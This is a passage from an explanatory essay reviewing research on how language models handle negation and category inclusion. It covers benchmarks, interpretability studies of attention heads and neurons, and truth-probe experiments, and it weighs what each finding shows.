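They also put the affirmative sentence first, as in "An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of", and errors became far more common. Errors increased further when they replaced *expectorant* with a meaningless marker, so that the models had no facts to draw on. The models were apparently copying from the previous sentence, as Kassner and Schütze had seen BERT do.

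Other questions asked whether a second sentence follows from a first. For example, "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had" entails "Some people have not had the opportunities you have had". A model that treats "not all" as "none" can still answer this question correctly, but questions designed around such misreadings can reveal the error. GPT-3, with 175 billion connections, did no better than the smallest model on most of the tests. InstructGPT, a version further trained to follow instructions, did much better, and improved again when told in the prompt that the question required reasoning about negation.

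| Task | Guessing | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two words synonyms or antonyms? | 50% | 50.1% | 68.7% | 78.0% |
| Does it follow? (*not* added to the main verb, two possible answers) | 50% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |
| Does it follow? (*not* added to the main verb, three possible answers) | 33% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| Does it follow? (*not* covers part of the sentence) | 33% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% |

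The evidence is too weak to conclude that text prediction doesn't teach negation and instruction training does. Earlier work had found that models without instruction training did little better than chance on "does it follow" questions even without negation, so GPT-3's trouble may have been with the format. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what InstructGPT had been trained on, and Truong and colleagues pointed out that its training might have included similar exercises. On the fill-in questions, InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3. Truong and colleagues also tried a few of the hard examples on ChatGPT, found that it did well, and warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

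Most of these collections were small, but García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) generated about 400,000 sentences of common knowledge for *This is not a Dataset*. Some were true and some false, and about two thirds contained negation. They reported that the largest open models of the time judged the affirmative sentences well, but on the negated ones relied on superficial cues that didn't carry over from one kind of negative sentence to another, even after training on examples from the collection.

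A set of this kind can detect two of negation's neighbours at once. A model that ignores *not* will accept "Robins are not birds", and a model that takes *not* as a sign of falsehood will reject "Robins are not fish". The set is less suited to detecting a model that switches to the opposite, because a model can judge a sentence true or false without saying what follows from it. The failure to carry cues over is more telling, since someone who has the concept of negation can apply it to a sentence form they haven't practised.

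Some of the errors disappear with a better prompt. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) tried adding a warning about negation or giving the model a persona. Overall accuracy rose by up to 3.17%, but it rose by up to 25.14% on questions with what they call distractor negation. At least on those questions, some models were already capable of better answers than they had given.

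### Negating the whole sentence

None of the tests so far asks a model to tell the negation of a sentence from other sentences that merely conflict with it. So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, designed one that does. Each of its 1,261 test items gives a sentence, mostly a long one from an encyclopedia, with four candidates for its negation:

- the negation of the whole sentence,
- a local negation, in which *not* applies to one clause only,
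- a contradiction without *not*, such as "born in Italy" for "born in France",
- a paraphrase, which means the same as the original.

For simple sentences the right answer negates the main verb. For compound sentences So and colleagues use the rules of logic, writing Neg for negation:

Neg(P and Q) = Neg(P) or Neg(Q)

Neg(P or Q) = Neg(P) and Neg(Q)

The negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he did not do at least one of the two. "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" is a local negation, which denies only the second claim, while "He did neither" is too strong because it denies both.

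| Submitted? | Attended? | He did both | He did not do both | He submitted and did not attend | He did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | false | false | false |
| yes | no | false | true | true | false |
| no | yes | false | true | false | false |
| no | no | false | true | false | true |

Only "He did not do both" has the opposite truth value to the original in every row. The sentences in the last two columns are contraries of the original, as "cold" is of "hot".

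A model's choice among the four options can show which neighbour it confuses with negation. A model that replaces a word with its opposite, or with another member of the same category, should pick the contradiction. So and colleagues count *happy* and *unhappy* as contradictory in this sense, since a person can be neither, but accept *dead* as the negation of *alive*. A model that only looks for the word *not* can usually rule out two options but must guess between the other two.

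Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters typically erred by choosing the local negation, and they did worst on compound sentences. Training on 3,772 sentences paired with their correct negations reduced the errors, but the tendency remained. Larger models generally did better, as did most models with instruction training. When So and colleagues were preparing the test, they asked models to write negations, but the models often wrote local ones, and people eventually wrote both kinds by hand.

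So these models had trouble with the scope of *not*, the part of the sentence it applies to, rather than ignoring the word or simply taking it for the opposite. The test leaves out double negation. It also treats "if P, Q" as logic textbooks do, so that the negation of "If it rains, she stays in" is "It rains and she does not stay in". That rule is debatable, since many English speakers would offer "If it rains, she doesn't stay in" instead.

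Jung, So and colleagues (2026) report in *Thunder-KoNUBench* that negation lowers models' performance in Korean, as it does in English. They tested 47 models on sentences that reflect how often each kind of negation occurs in real Korean text.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) tests 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It focuses on words like *probably* and *might*, but half of its main questions are negated. A typical item states that Savir must be at a party and asks whether it is true that he will probably be there. The correct answer is yes, but it changes to no if *false* replaces *true* in the question.

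Hasan and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the same negation. Some questions began with "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and others with "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Strictly speaking, both versions have the same answer.

| Model | *incorrect*, *invalid* | *not correct*, *not valid* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |
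| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| All 29 models | 52.3% | 33.6% |

Both a model that ignored *not* and an ordinary English speaker would produce scores like those on the right. "Is it not correct that Savir will probably come?" usually invites agreement, so someone who thinks that he will probably come answers "yes". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. The scores fit this reading well. A model that guessed between the two answers would score about 50%, so Sonnet's 17.5% means that it consistently gave the answer that was marked wrong. If the marks were reversed, Sonnet would score 82.5% and Opus 79.2%, slightly above what each scored with *incorrect* and *invalid*.

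The ambiguity doesn't fully explain the scores. "Is it not probable that" also sounds like an invitation to agree, but the 29 models averaged 56.5% on it, about the same as on "Is it incorrect that", compared with 29.2% on "Does it not follow that".

The questions that have no valid conclusion have a second problem. "Savir might be at the party" doesn't imply that he probably will be, so the benchmark scores "no" as correct for "Is it true that it is probable?" and "yes" as correct for "Is it false that it is probable?" But the premise doesn't establish how probable it is, and a careful reader could answer "no" to both. The scoring treats "it doesn't follow that p" and "it follows that not-p" as equivalent, although they differ in the scope of the negation. "Yes" is clearly right when the question is instead worded "Is it invalid to conclude that".

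The scores of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, suggest that it made this distinction. It scored 100% on the questions with *valid* and *invalid*, 87% on those with *correct* and *incorrect*, and 85% on those with *true* and *false*. Four of the fifteen question templates have no valid conclusion, and half of the questions from those four are negated. These negated questions make up about 13% of the total, so a model that answered "no" to all of them and got everything else right would score 87%. Gemma scored 50% on "Does it follow" and "Does it not follow" together, which is exactly the score a model would get by answering every plain question correctly and interpreting every negated one as "Doesn't it follow?"

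This explanation doesn't apply to the weaker models. The smallest Qwen 3 model was right on 99.7% of the affirmative questions whose answer was "yes" and on 3.0% of those whose answer was "no", so it said "yes" to nearly everything. Even without negation in the question, only 10 of the 29 models beat guessing on both kinds of answer. Always saying "yes" can also be mistaken for a grasp of negation, because it produces many correct answers on a badly balanced test.

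One pattern in the benchmark has two negations, as in "If Savir will probably come, then it is not probable that he will not." Across all models, accuracy on it was 57.8%, compared with 74.3% for the step from *probably* to *might*. Adding a third negation by negating the question lowered accuracy by an average of 33.5 points. But negating the question lowered accuracy on the *might* pattern by 41.7 points, so the drop was not caused by the accumulation of negations.

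Hasan and colleagues turned off written reasoning in the models that allowed it and set OpenAI's two open models to their lowest reasoning level, so their results describe the answers models give straight away. A person may well do better by writing out what "not invalid" means before answering, and the same may be true of a model.

A prefix may also be easier for models to learn from. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes a collection of text with over 200 expressions of negation. Further training on text with negations formed by prefixes and suffixes improved results on five benchmarks much more than training on text with single words such as *not*. If the models already had one general concept behind all these forms, it is hard to see why the form would matter so much. But many prefixes form contraries, as in *unhappy*, so training on them could teach a model about opposites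 without improving its grasp of negation.

### Prohibitions

Misreading a negation matters most when the negation forbids something. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, gave 16 models 14 ethical scenarios, worded either to propose an action or to rule it out. Open models endorsed the prohibited action 77% of the time after a simple negation and 100% of the time after a compound one. Elkins and Chun report the second figure as a 317% increase over the affirmative wording, which implies that the models endorsed the action about 24% of the time when it was proposed. Commercial models were steadier, but the wording still shifted their answers by 19–128%.

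Elkins and Chun describe the models as reading negated instructions as affirmations. If that were the whole explanation, a model should endorse an action equally often with and without the *not*, but the figures are 77% with it and 24% without it. A tendency to disagree would fit better. If a model rejected about three quarters of all statements, whatever their content, it would endorse the action about 25% of the time when given "They should do it", because rejecting that statement counts as opposing the action. It would endorse the action about 75% of the time when given "They should not do it", because rejecting that statement counts as endorsement.

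*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a companion study of 23 models, puts the answers to positive and negative wordings on a common scale and measures whether a model's decision stays the same. Inconsistency shows that the wording affected the decision, but not whether the model ignored the *not*, misjudged its scope or tends to disagree. To find out, one could add statements that every reasonable person accepts, some with *not* and some without, and see which ones the model rejects.

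## How models compute negation internally

A model that answers a negated question wrongly may have failed to work out what *not* excludes, or it may have worked this out in its middle layers and lost the result before answering. Two studies from 2026 traced the computation inside open models, and their results also bear on whether the models compute negation or a similar concept.

### Late layers that promote the wrong answer

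Zhou and colleagues tested six base models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models were sensitive to *not* but often completed prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" wrongly. One typical error was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Instruction training played no part in these errors because base models haven't had any.

The models' accuracy on negated prompts was near 50%. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the effect of *not* only partly offsets a steady pull towards the affirmative answer, rather than because the models were guessing. They tested copies of one model, OLMo 2, saved at different points in its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. That drop would occur if the model learned that *frog* goes with *amphibian* before it learned to handle *not*, but guessing would not produce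 it.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the source of the pull by disabling attention from one layer through to the last, and they tried every starting layer. In the affected layers, a token could attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, a marker with no content. The models already gave these two tokens 64–80% of their attention, so this restriction should disturb them less than a cruder method would.

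| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Removing part of the network made it more accurate, so the earlier layers must have contained better information about the answer than the final output showed. But the removal eliminated only 18–38% of the errors, depending on the model, and those figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the starting layer that scored best on the same test items. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, and late attention doesn't explain those errors.

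### Suppression and construction

Zhou and colleagues considered two ways in which the earlier layers might handle "An animal that is not an amphibian is a":

- **Suppression.** The word *animal* raises the probability of many animals, and the network then lowers the probability of the amphibians among them.
- **Construction.** The network combines *not* and *amphibian* into a representation of "not an amphibian", which raises the probability of suitable answers such as *dog*.

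Construction comes closer to meeting Evans's generality constraint, because it combines *not* with another concept and produces a result the network can use in later steps.

Researchers traced how Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B process negation. In the early layers, attention copies information about *not* to the position of the word it applies to, such as *amphibian*. By layer 4 of Llama's 32, a simple classifier could use the internal state at that position to detect almost perfectly whether the prompt contained a negation. Attention in the middle layers then carries information from that position to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Blocking attention around layer 14 sharply lowered Llama's accuracy on negated prompts, but blocking it around layer 17 raised accuracy.

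Zhou and colleagues examined the outputs of the middle layers with the logit lens, a method that treats an intermediate result as if it were the network's final one and lists the tokens it makes most and least probable. When the prompt excluded gases, the middle layers promoted "solid". They promoted "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for places not near the ocean.

Another language model then checked the ten most promoted tokens in each of nine layers. In over 80% of examples, it found at least one token that fitted the negated phrase. In over 30% of examples, it found that the least probable tokens included words for the excluded concept, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models use both processes and that construction matters more.

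The two percentages are hard to compare. Many more words fit "not in Europe" than fit "Europe", so signs of construction would be easier to find even if both processes were equally strong. The checking model also had 90 tokens to search for each prompt, and its instructions allowed loose connections, such as "Remaining" for "not biodegradable". Zhou and colleagues themselves examined about 20 examples in more detail and found interpretable components that promoted suitable answers in 8 of them. One component promoted "Windows" and ".exe" for operating systems that are not open source.

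Even so, the logit lens results count against the possibility that the word *not* just makes a model less certain of everything. If that were its only effect, we would not expect "inland" to rise to the top of the list.

### Repeating the answer that the question excludes

Yoon and colleagues tested a wider range of questions, including the one about Madrid. Each of their 105,048 examples pairs a question with a negated version that uses *not*, *n't*, *never* or *by no means*. The questions come from six existing collections, which cover facts, reasoning about invented people and places, and pictures. For questions that a model answered correctly without the negation, the table shows how often it gave a different answer to the negated version.

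| Model | Changed its answer | Changed answers that were of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 97.8% |

When the models changed their answers, they nearly always named something of the right kind, such as another city in place of Madrid. But even the best model repeated its original answer more than a third of the time. The open models repeated theirs more often when they had been more confident in it, which is surprising because knowing the capital of Spain should make it easier to name something else.

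GPT-5.6 Luna screened the questions and removed 17% of them, mostly because *never* changed the meaning. Some very odd questions remained, such as "Who is never the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" and "What is by no means the color of the clean shirt?" Yoon and colleagues give no scores for people, so nobody knows how often a person would make the same error.

The paper also doesn't report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned at length before answering. If the models didn't, their scores may understate what they can do.

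### A shared signal and a favourite alternative

Yoon and colleagues then traced the computation in four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They began with cases where the model had successfully changed its answer. As in Zhou and colleagues' study, the effect of *not* passed through other words before reaching the end of the prompt. In Gemma it went first to the words that specify the kind of answer needed, such as "the capital of", and very little went directly to the end.

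Adding *not* to a question changed Gemma's internal state at the end of the prompt in much the same way whatever the question was about. Yoon and colleagues compared the change for each question with the average change and found a mean similarity of 0.85, on a measure where 1 means that two changes point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. When they subtracted the average change from the internal state for a negated question, Gemma went back to the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

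This is the kind of evidence that Peacocke's and Evans's requirements call for, because a single internal change had the same effect on questions about many subjects. However, the change failed to restore the original answer in more than half of cases, and its effect was weaker outside the Gemma family. In one comparison, subtracting the average change raised the share of original answers from 1% to 12% in Qwen 3.5 9B and left it at about 20% in Llama 3.1 8B. Other layers worked better for those two models, but the effect was still smaller than in Gemma.

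Once the signal reaches the end of the prompt, three things change in the later layers:

- **Retrieval of the original answer weakens.** Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms working side by side. One head in Gemma normally gives about 36% of its attention to words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". In successful negated cases it gives them about 9%.
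- **The kind of answer gets more attention.** Other heads attend more to phrases such as "the capital of", which makes cities in general more probable.
- **Particular alternatives gain.** Some of the network's individual units, called neurons, promote certain members of the category, such as Paris.

To test whether these components mattered, Yoon and colleagues reset five heads and 256 neurons to the values they have when *not* is absent. This reversed about 35% of the shift in Gemma's preference from the original answer to the new one, compared with about 2% for randomly chosen components.

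Within a category, the neurons tended to promote the same alternatives even when the original answers differed. In effect, Gemma had a default answer for negated questions in each category, and did not reliably change it according to which answer the question excluded.

When Gemma repeated the original answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. The head that normally attends to "Spain" still gave words like it 17% of its attention. Yoon and colleagues tried to correct these failures by doubling the changes in the neurons and removing what five heads retrieved from the answer-related words. Together these steps stopped the repetition in 42% of cases, and almost all of the effect came from doubling the neuron changes.

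They suggest that the model repeats itself when suppression is too weak to overcome its support for the original answer, which would explain why it repeats confident answers more often. But they found no sign in any of the four models that the heads they studied supported the original answer more in failures than in successes, so the link with confidence is still unexplained.

A training method based on this diagnosis worked well. It takes the change that *not* already makes to the model's scores for possible answers and enlarges it:

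target scores = plain scores + β × (negated scores − plain scores)

In an invented example, Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 on the plain question, and adding *not* changes these scores to 8 and 7, so Madrid still leads. The method uses the smallest β that puts Paris ahead by 4 points, Madrid's original lead. With β at about 2.7, the target scores are 4.7 for Madrid and 8.7 for Paris. When the original answer is more confident, the method requires a larger reversal.

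After Gemma was trained in this way on one collection, it changed its answer on 97% of new questions from that collection, up from 58%, and on 85% of questions from the other five, up from 47%. This doesn't prove that Gemma could already handle negation, because the training may have taught it to. But enlarging the change would not have helped if the change had originally pointed in the wrong direction.

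### Whether the two studies disagree

Zhou and colleagues found mostly construction and attributed the errors to a separate process that overrides it, whereas Yoon and colleagues found a larger role for suppression and attributed the errors to weakness in the negation process itself. Even the neurons that favour an alternative worked largely by suppression. Doubling these neurons' changes made the original answer far less probable and the alternative slightly less probable, so the alternative gained only relative to the original answer.

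The difference may come partly from the tasks. "Not an amphibian" excludes a whole class, so the network would have to suppress frogs, newts and all the rest. Much of what remains falls under familiar concepts such as MAMMAL and BIRD, which the network can promote instead. "Not the capital of Spain" excludes only Madrid, and no familiar concept covers what remains, so suppression suits that task better.

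The two accounts of the errors may also overlap. The late attention that promotes *frog* and the heads that retrieve "Madrid" both supply the answer the question would have without *not*. But they don't seem equally important. Removing what five heads retrieved stopped only about 5% of Gemma's repetitions, a much smaller effect than Zhou and colleagues got by disabling all late attention. The studies used different models and very different numbers of heads, so the comparison is rough. Neither study ran both interventions on both sets of questions in the same model, which would show whether the studies found one process or two.

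### Is a favourite alternative negation?

Switching to another member of the same category can look like negation. The neurons that promote Paris whatever the original answer was fit this description, as does some of what Zhou and colleagues call construction. "Solid" is a contrary of "gas", not its negation, because a liquid is neither. Both studies asked models to name something that the negation leaves open, so a model could answer correctly by giving a contrary. A prompt such as "A substance that is not a gas and not a solid is a" would be a better test, because a network that treated "not a gas" as "solid" would tend towards "solid", which the prompt rules out.

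Yoon and colleagues' data include a contrast test of this sort in the questions where the excluded answer is also the model's favourite. A model that always switched to its favourite would fail all of them, while one that used the excluded answer to rule out candidates would do as well on them as on other questions. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 34% of these questions and 53% of the others, which fits neither description. The real gap may be smaller, because Yoon and colleagues defined the favourite as the most common answer to negated questions of a given kind, including answers that repeated the excluded one. An answer that Gemma often failed to avoid was therefore more likely to be counted as its favourite.

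One of their comparison methods shows how well the neighbour can imitate negation. They trained another copy of Gemma on negated questions, each paired with an acceptable alternative taken from a different question. On new questions from the same collection, it changed its answer 97% of the time. Its score had risen because it had learned a stock answer for each category, which made up about 92% of its responses there on average. When the excluded answer was the one it usually gave, it changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before this training.

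The ordinary version of Gemma does more than this. Its retrieval of "Madrid" weakens because the question is about Spain, so part of the process depends on what the question excludes. Someone who has the concept NOT may also favour "Paris" out of habit, but would reject it when the question excluded it. In Gemma, the excluded answer only becomes less likely, often not by enough to stop Gemma from giving it.

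### Truth and its reversal

*Not* has other uses besides naming an alternative. Negation is defined in terms of truth, and researchers have studied this aspect of it with truth probes, which are meant to predict from a model's internal state whether a statement is true.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe of this kind on affirmative statements, and it did well on new ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, using a model that their post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* identifies as LLaMA 30b. The probe failed on statements negated with *not*. It had apparently learned to detect a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

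Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure. They described the internal state for a statement with this formula:

state ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G separates true statements from false ones whether or not they are negated. The direction t_P also separates them, but with the opposite sign for negated statements.

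It is easier to see what t_P tracks by working out τ·p for four sentences:

| Statement | τ | p | τ·p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column shows the truth value each sentence would have without *not*. So t_P is consistent with a system that ignores *not*, or only registers which places go together, while t_G is consistent with a system that has applied *not* to the rest of the sentence.

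In affirmative sentences the two directions always agree, so a probe trained only on those learns their sum, t_G + t_P. For a negated statement, the state differs from the topic average by τ(t_G − t_P). Reading this along the sum gives a score of

τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

where the double bars stand for length. If the two directions are equally long, the score is zero and the probe can only guess. If t_P is longer, the probe calls true statements false and false ones true.

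Bürger and colleagues found that t_G worked on topics left out of its training, on sentences with *and* and *or*, and on German translations. The same pattern appeared in the base version of LLaMA 3 8B, so the model didn't need instruction training to acquire it.

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer in each model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of four models, using sentences about the locations of cities. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on affirmative sentences at layers 4–10 misclassified almost every negated sentence. At layer 7, t_P, the truth direction that reverses under negation, accounted for much more of the difference between true and false statements than t_G, the direction that stays the same. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two contributed about equally. In the middle layers,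 t_G accounted for more of the difference, and probes trained on affirmative sentences also worked on negated ones.

This pattern suggests that the network first represents whether Paris is in Australia and only later takes account of *not*. That fits Zhou and colleagues' study of the base version of the same model, where information about *not* had reached the relevant word by layer 4 but the attention that mattered most for the answer came around layer 14. For simple statements about cities, the order in Llama also looks rather similar to the one suggested by research on people, who seem to first retrieve the meaning without *not* and then use it to work out what to exclude. Yoon and colleagues cite that research and argue that language models don't work this way, a contrast that the Llama result qualifies.

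These results come from simple statements and models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For simple facts, the best direction for telling true from false changed almost completely when Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct instead of just presenting it. Probes trained on simple facts also failed on statements that required counting several cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, but it uses a low standard for success, which is any result better than chance.

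Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models' answers depended on the directions they found, and the probes may detect something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to identify the false answers, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same role. A probe that fails this way might be tracking what the imagined speaker would accept. Even then, the models could have the concept of negation, because a conspiracy theorist who accepts that the moon landing was faked also rejects the statement that it was not faked.

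## Whether models treat inclusion as more than similarity

A system that judged only similarity would answer most everyday questions about inclusion correctly. It would call a robin a bird and not a tool, because robins resemble the typical bird and don't resemble the typical tool. This table lists similarity as one of four neighbours of inclusion.

| Relation | Example | Runs one way only | Passes along chains | Passes on properties |
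|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | robins, birds | yes | yes | always |
| Similarity | bats, birds | no | no | often |
| Association | dogs, leashes | no | no | rarely |
| Part and whole | wheels, cars | yes | usually | sometimes |
| Same wider category | robins, sparrows | no | yes | often |

Checking whether a relation runs only one way distinguishes inclusion from three of the relations it could be confused with, because those run both ways. If bats are like birds, for example, then birds are like bats. The check doesn't distinguish inclusion from the relation of part to whole, which also runs one way and passes along chains. A finger is part of a hand and a hand is part of an arm, so a finger is part of an arm. But what is true of everything in a category is also true of its subcategories, while a part doesn't necessarily have the properties of the whole. If every bird has a heart, then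 every robin has one, but a car's wheels don't have an engine just because the car does.

Judging inclusion by similarity also leads to two kinds of mistake. It underrates atypical members of a category, such as penguins, which are birds just as much as robins are, and it overrates similar outsiders, such as bats. A test in which every member is typical and every outsider is very different can't show whether a model is using similarity or inclusion.

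A property of a category is certain to hold for a subcategory only if every member of the category has it. Most people accept "Birds can fly" and know that penguins can't, so someone who denies that penguins can fly may still understand that penguins are birds.

### Hypernyms in early models

BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words, did well at first. Allyson Ettinger found in 2020 that it reliably supplied the hypernyms of nouns (the words for their broader categories), according to *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023). For example, it would complete "A robin is a" with *bird*.

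Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues then examined whether this success was systematic. BERT could name the hypernym for a singular noun, but not consistently for its plural. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird also knows that robins are birds, so BERT may have learned only how certain sentences usually continue. *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) summarizes their conclusion as being that BERT lacked "a systematic conceptual understanding" of the relation. Plural sentences may also be harder simply because adjectives often follow a phrase like "Robins are".

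Michael Hanna and David Mareček (2021) prompted BERT for hypernyms and found that its knowledge was weaker for uncommon words. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng (2022) tested BERT on chains of categories and found that its predictions were not fully transitive.

*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) tested whether BERT could learn which relations hold in only one direction. After training on facts with symmetric relations, BERT treated every relation as symmetric. Given a fact linking e to f, it completed the reversed fact with e almost every time. The paper acknowledges that this test was unfair, because the training contained no evidence that any relation ran only one way. When the training included one-way facts, BERT memorised them but recognised only 14.85% of new ones as one-way. The paper cautions that much larger training sets might give a different result.

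BERT did contain information from which inclusion could be worked out. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Limisiewicz and Mareček that used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning. Their probes used BERT's internal states to predict a word's depth in the hierarchy and the number of steps between two words. About twenty dimensions of the internal state were enough to predict both accurately.

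In a simple tree, distance and depth determine inclusion. A category includes a deeper one exactly when the number of steps between them equals their difference in depth. Suppose *animal* has depth 1, *bird* and *mammal* have depth 2, and *robin* has depth 3. *Robin* and *bird* differ in depth by 1 and are 1 step apart, so *bird* includes *robin*. *Robin* and *mammal* also differ in depth by 1, but the path between them goes up to *animal* and down again, which takes 3 steps, so *mammal* does not include *robin*. The experiment does not show whether BERT represented inclusion itself or only the distances and depths that determine it.

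### Properties that an invented animal should inherit

In *COMPS* (short for "conceptual minimal pair sentences"), Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested whether 22 models assign properties to the right categories and pass those properties on to new categories. The largest was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

The first part has 49,280 pairs such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly", covering 521 categories and 3,645 properties. A model gets a pair right if it gives the phrase "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". The properties come from an earlier survey that asked people to describe everyday things, but people leave out what is obvious. They mentioned breathing for only 6 of the 152 animals. Researchers filled in such gaps by hand, because otherwise a model might have lost a point for correctly attributing breathing to bears.

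The choice of wrong answers is what makes the test hard. For "has striped patterns", where the right answer is *zebra*, Misra and colleagues used four alternatives:

- *horse*, the closest to *zebra* in WordNet,
- *deer*, which shares the most properties with it,
- *giraffe*, whose name occurs in the most similar contexts,
- *bat*, chosen at random.

Models did well when the alternative was random and much worse when it was close to the correct option. The best score on close alternatives was 76%, only slightly above the weakest model's 71% on random ones. GPT-J preferred the correct option to all four alternatives on only 53% of items, though guessing would have given about 6%.

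These models did better on statements of inclusion, such as "is a mammal", than on statements about what something looked like or did. The best score for beating all four alternatives was 71% on statements of inclusion, compared with 43–57% on other kinds of property.

The other parts of the test introduce an invented animal, which should inherit its properties from a familiar one. The table gives the 22 models' average accuracy on the animal items, where guessing would score 50%.

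| Version | Right sentence | Wrong sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A robin can fly. | A penguin can fly. | 67.1% |
| Invented word | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distraction first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, but ending "a dax can fly." | 59.2% |
| Distraction in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, but ending "a dax can fly." | 47.2% |

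The invented word caused no trouble by itself. But a model could pass that version without any inheritance, because *robin* appears in one sentence and *penguin* in the other, and *robin* goes better with *fly*. The models were also inconsistent. If a model wrongly prefers "A penguin can fly" to "A robin can fly", consistent inheritance would lead it to prefer the wug that is a penguin. In 41.3% of such cases, the models instead chose the wug that is a robin, which is correct but doesn't follow from their answers about robins and penguins.

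The distracting sentence puts *robin* and *penguin* into both alternatives, so their presence alone no longer helps a model choose between them. A model that always gave the property to the last invented animal mentioned would be right every time when the distraction came first and wrong every time when it came in between. Average accuracy is likewise higher when the distraction comes first, and it is about 53% overall.

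Larger models that predict text from left to right leaned further toward the wrong answer. GPT-J scored as much as 26.2 points below chance when a distracting sentence came in between, even though Misra and colleagues counted only items it had got right without the distraction. On one item, GPT-J correctly gave "has hooves" a higher log-probability for a fep that is a horse (−2.2) than for a fep that is a dog (−3.4). After "A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog", it wrongly gave "has hooves" a higher log-probability for the wug (−3.1) than for the fep (−3.6).

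Misra and colleagues also gave smaller samples of 1,200 pairs to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained at a much larger scale. All four sizes of GPT-3 did worse than chance with the distraction in between. Without it, the largest scored about 90%, as did versions trained further on code or human instructions. The further training did not notably improve results with the distraction. Changing the invented words or writing "is a type of" instead of "is a" made little difference to the overall pattern.

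It is less clear that these models lacked the concept of inclusion. When a passage introduces two invented animals, a model has to keep track of which one is the robin before it can attribute a robin's properties to it. Even a system that fully grasped inclusion would make the same errors if it lost track. A useful control would end the same passages with "Therefore, a wug is a robin" and "Therefore, a dax is a robin", which require remembering which animal is which but not inferring its properties. Misra and colleagues also gave the models no instructions or worked examples, and they point out that nobody had tested whether people resist the same distraction.

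COMPS tested models only up to 2022. Later work found that instruction tuning improves property inheritance, so the next experiment used instruction-tuned models.

### Penguins, bats and bees

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) directly compared the roles of category membership and similarity. They built on Steven Sloman's 1998 finding that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. Sloman suggested that people may only compute how similar two categories are, without consulting a stored hierarchy.

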